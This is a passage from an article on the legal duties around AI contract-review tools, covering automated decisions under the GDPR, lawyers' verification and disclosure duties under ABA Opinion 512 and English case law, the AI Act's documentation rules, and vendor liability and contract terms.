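Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automatically refusing someone a loan agreement is a typical example, while approving a liability cap between two companies is not, even though the contract names its signatories.

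Under Article 22's exceptions, an organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. If the basis is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because the decision is no longer solely automated, but it does not take a tool off the AI Act's high-risk list. Guidance from European data protection authorities rules out token review and calls for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 uses a similar test of whether there was meaningful human involvement. An override log showing that a manager approved 600 refusals in an hour would weaken a company's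 claim that its review was meaningful.

A company cannot always avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final step to someone else. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A contract tool that rates individual customers "accept" or "refuse" could raise the same issue, even if a salesperson sends the letter.

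The court's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned a person's right to an explanation of an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

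That last suggestion is a counterfactual. It could help someone who wants to apply again, but as with the public housing refusals, it may give one true ground for refusal and leave the applicant to fail on another. The words "actually applied" require more than a plausible account, so a company whose language model writes a reason after the decision should be careful about presenting that reason as the procedure that produced the result.

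Dun & Bradstreet also relied on trade secrets, but the court did not accept secrecy as an automatic ground for refusing the request. A company that wants to withhold information on this ground must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests. A customer that uses a vendor's tool for decisions about people should therefore ensure that its contract with the vendor lets it obtain and hand over that information.

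### What lawyers must understand, check and tell clients

In the United States, the main guidance is the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, which applies existing ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory. Each state adopts its own binding rules, but most follow the association's model closely. Under the opinion, lawyers must have a reasonable and current understanding of the capabilities and limits of the particular tool they use, but they do not have to become experts in AI.

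The opinion requires a degree of independent verification appropriate to the tool and the task. In one of its examples, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts would not necessarily have to read them all, if the lawyer had already tested the tool by reading a smaller set and found its summaries of them accurate.

Testing a tool on a sample of contracts is reasonable for terms that appear in every contract, but much less so for rare ones. If one agreement in 20 contains an uncapped indemnity, there is a 36% chance that a random test set of 20 agreements will contain none, and the lawyer would learn nothing about whether the tool finds them. A firm relying on the opinion's example should choose test contracts that contain the clauses it most fears missing.

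Under the opinion, a lawyer must answer truthfully if the client asks about AI, and must disclose its use unprompted if the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the matter. The duty to disclose unprompted would surely cover advice to accept unlimited liability because a tool rated the risk as low, but not the use of a tool to alphabetize definitions.

Confidentiality can also require disclosure. A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough. The client has to understand why the lawyer wants to use the tool and what the risks are, including that the information could later appear in someone else's output.

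England and Wales rely more on general duties. The Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct requires competent service, makes supervising solicitors accountable for work done through others, and provides for clients to receive enough information to make informed decisions. These duties apply to the use of contract tools, although they don't mention such tools. In June 2025, the High Court ruled on *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, two cases in which lawyers had cited authorities that did not exist. It held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them. It also held that the same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's research, as the solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had relied on his client's.

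The court added that guidance alone was not enough and that those running law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures. The case concerned legal research for court. In contract review, the authoritative source is the signed agreement with its schedules and amendments. A solicitor who checks only the tool's quotations has not checked whether the tool left anything out.

### Who must tell whom

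"Disclosure" covers several duties that people often confuse. The vendor knows the most about the tool's accuracy but has the weakest general duty to share that knowledge. Under Opinion 512, lawyers should understand a tool's limits, but the opinion cannot require a software company to measure them.

The AI Act has a related gap. Since August 2025, suppliers of general-purpose models, except many open-source ones, have had to document them well enough for software makers to understand their capabilities and limitations, so a contract-tool vendor that builds on such a model can expect some information about it. But the Act does not require the vendor to give its own customers equivalent documentation unless the finished tool is high-risk. Documentation for a general model also would not show how often the finished tool misses an indemnity.

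A lawyer has a duty to tell clients what they need to know to make decisions. Telling a client that "a tool searched all 1,000 contracts, and a lawyer read only the 83 it flagged" is more useful than saying that the firm uses AI, because the client can then decide whether to pay for more checking.

Courts care mainly about whether a filing is accurate. New York's Part 161, a rule on AI in court papers, does not govern private contract negotiations. It becomes relevant if a dispute over the contract reaches court and a lawyer relies on the tool's findings in a brief. The ordinary penalties for false citations also apply then, as they did to the lawyers in *Withers*.

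A party negotiating a contract generally has no right to know which software the other side used, but the other side's lawyers must not mislead it. If a customer asks whether a person has reviewed the supplier's draft, the supplier's lawyer can decline to answer, but should not say yes if all anyone did was click "approve".

| Safeguard | Who is bound | For which use | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
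| Declared accuracy and instructions (AI Act, Articles 13 and 15) | Provider | High-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Ability to override and stop (Article 14) | Provider | High-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Competent overseers and logs (Article 26) | Deployer | High-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Decisions based on most high-risk systems | Depends on the high-risk classification |
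| Support for AI literacy (Article 4) | Provider and deployer | All contract tools | Binding now, with no set level |
| Notice of interaction with AI (Article 50) | Provider | Tools that deal directly with people | Binding since 2 August 2026 |
| Human intervention and explanation (GDPR) | Organisation making the decision | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on a person | Binding now, with exceptions |
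| Understanding and verification | Lawyers | All client work | Binding through professional rules; Opinion 512 itself is advisory |
| Telling the client about AI | Lawyers | Significant decisions, confidential data in some tools, direct questions | Depends on the jurisdiction and the facts |
| Rules on AI in filings (Part 161) | People filing in New York's courts | Court papers only | Does not cover contract negotiations |
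| Miss rates for each type of clause | Nobody, by general rule | Ordinary contract review | Only if the vendor agrees to it |

### Liability and the vendor's own contract

If a contract tool misses a clause and the client loses money, the client will normally seek compensation from the lawyer. The lawyer agreed to provide competent advice and can't defend a negligence claim by blaming the software, though careful testing and checking may help show that the work met the required standard. Whether the lawyer can recover anything from the vendor depends mostly on the contract between them.

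European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law, and it will cover products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive also makes evidence easier to obtain and defects easier to prove in technically complex cases.

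But only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property or loss of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, and purely financial loss does not by itself create liability under it. A company that discovers an unlimited indemnity in its contract has usually suffered purely financial loss. The law firm that missed the clause can't use the directive to recover what it owes from the vendor either.

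The vendor's terms therefore matter a great deal. In a hypothetical case, a law firm pays £40,000 a year for a tool whose terms cap the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees. The tool misses an exception, the client loses £2 million and the firm has to pay. Even if the firm proves that the vendor broke the contract, it recovers at most £40,000, or 2% of the loss. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are reluctant to do so for a business that could have negotiated or insured against the risk, and they would probably treat a firm of contract lawyers the same way.

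Terms that tell users to verify all output make recovery even harder, because the vendor can argue that the firm's failure to check caused the loss. That argument is fair for a misquoted clause, which the firm could have caught in seconds, but less fair for an omission if the vendor sold the tool on the promise that nobody would need to read the whole contract. A buyer should get such promises written into the agreement, since many contracts try to exclude statements made in a demonstration.

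A large customer might negotiate a higher liability cap, but a small firm probably can't. It may have more success asking for terms the vendor can easily grant, such as access to existing test results with the raw counts, notice before the underlying model changes, and a right to export logs and keep them for as long as a client could sue. It can also ask the vendor to state which uses are prohibited. If the vendor won't disclose how often the tool misses liability exceptions, the firm can run its own test during a trial period and refuse to sign until it has seen the result.
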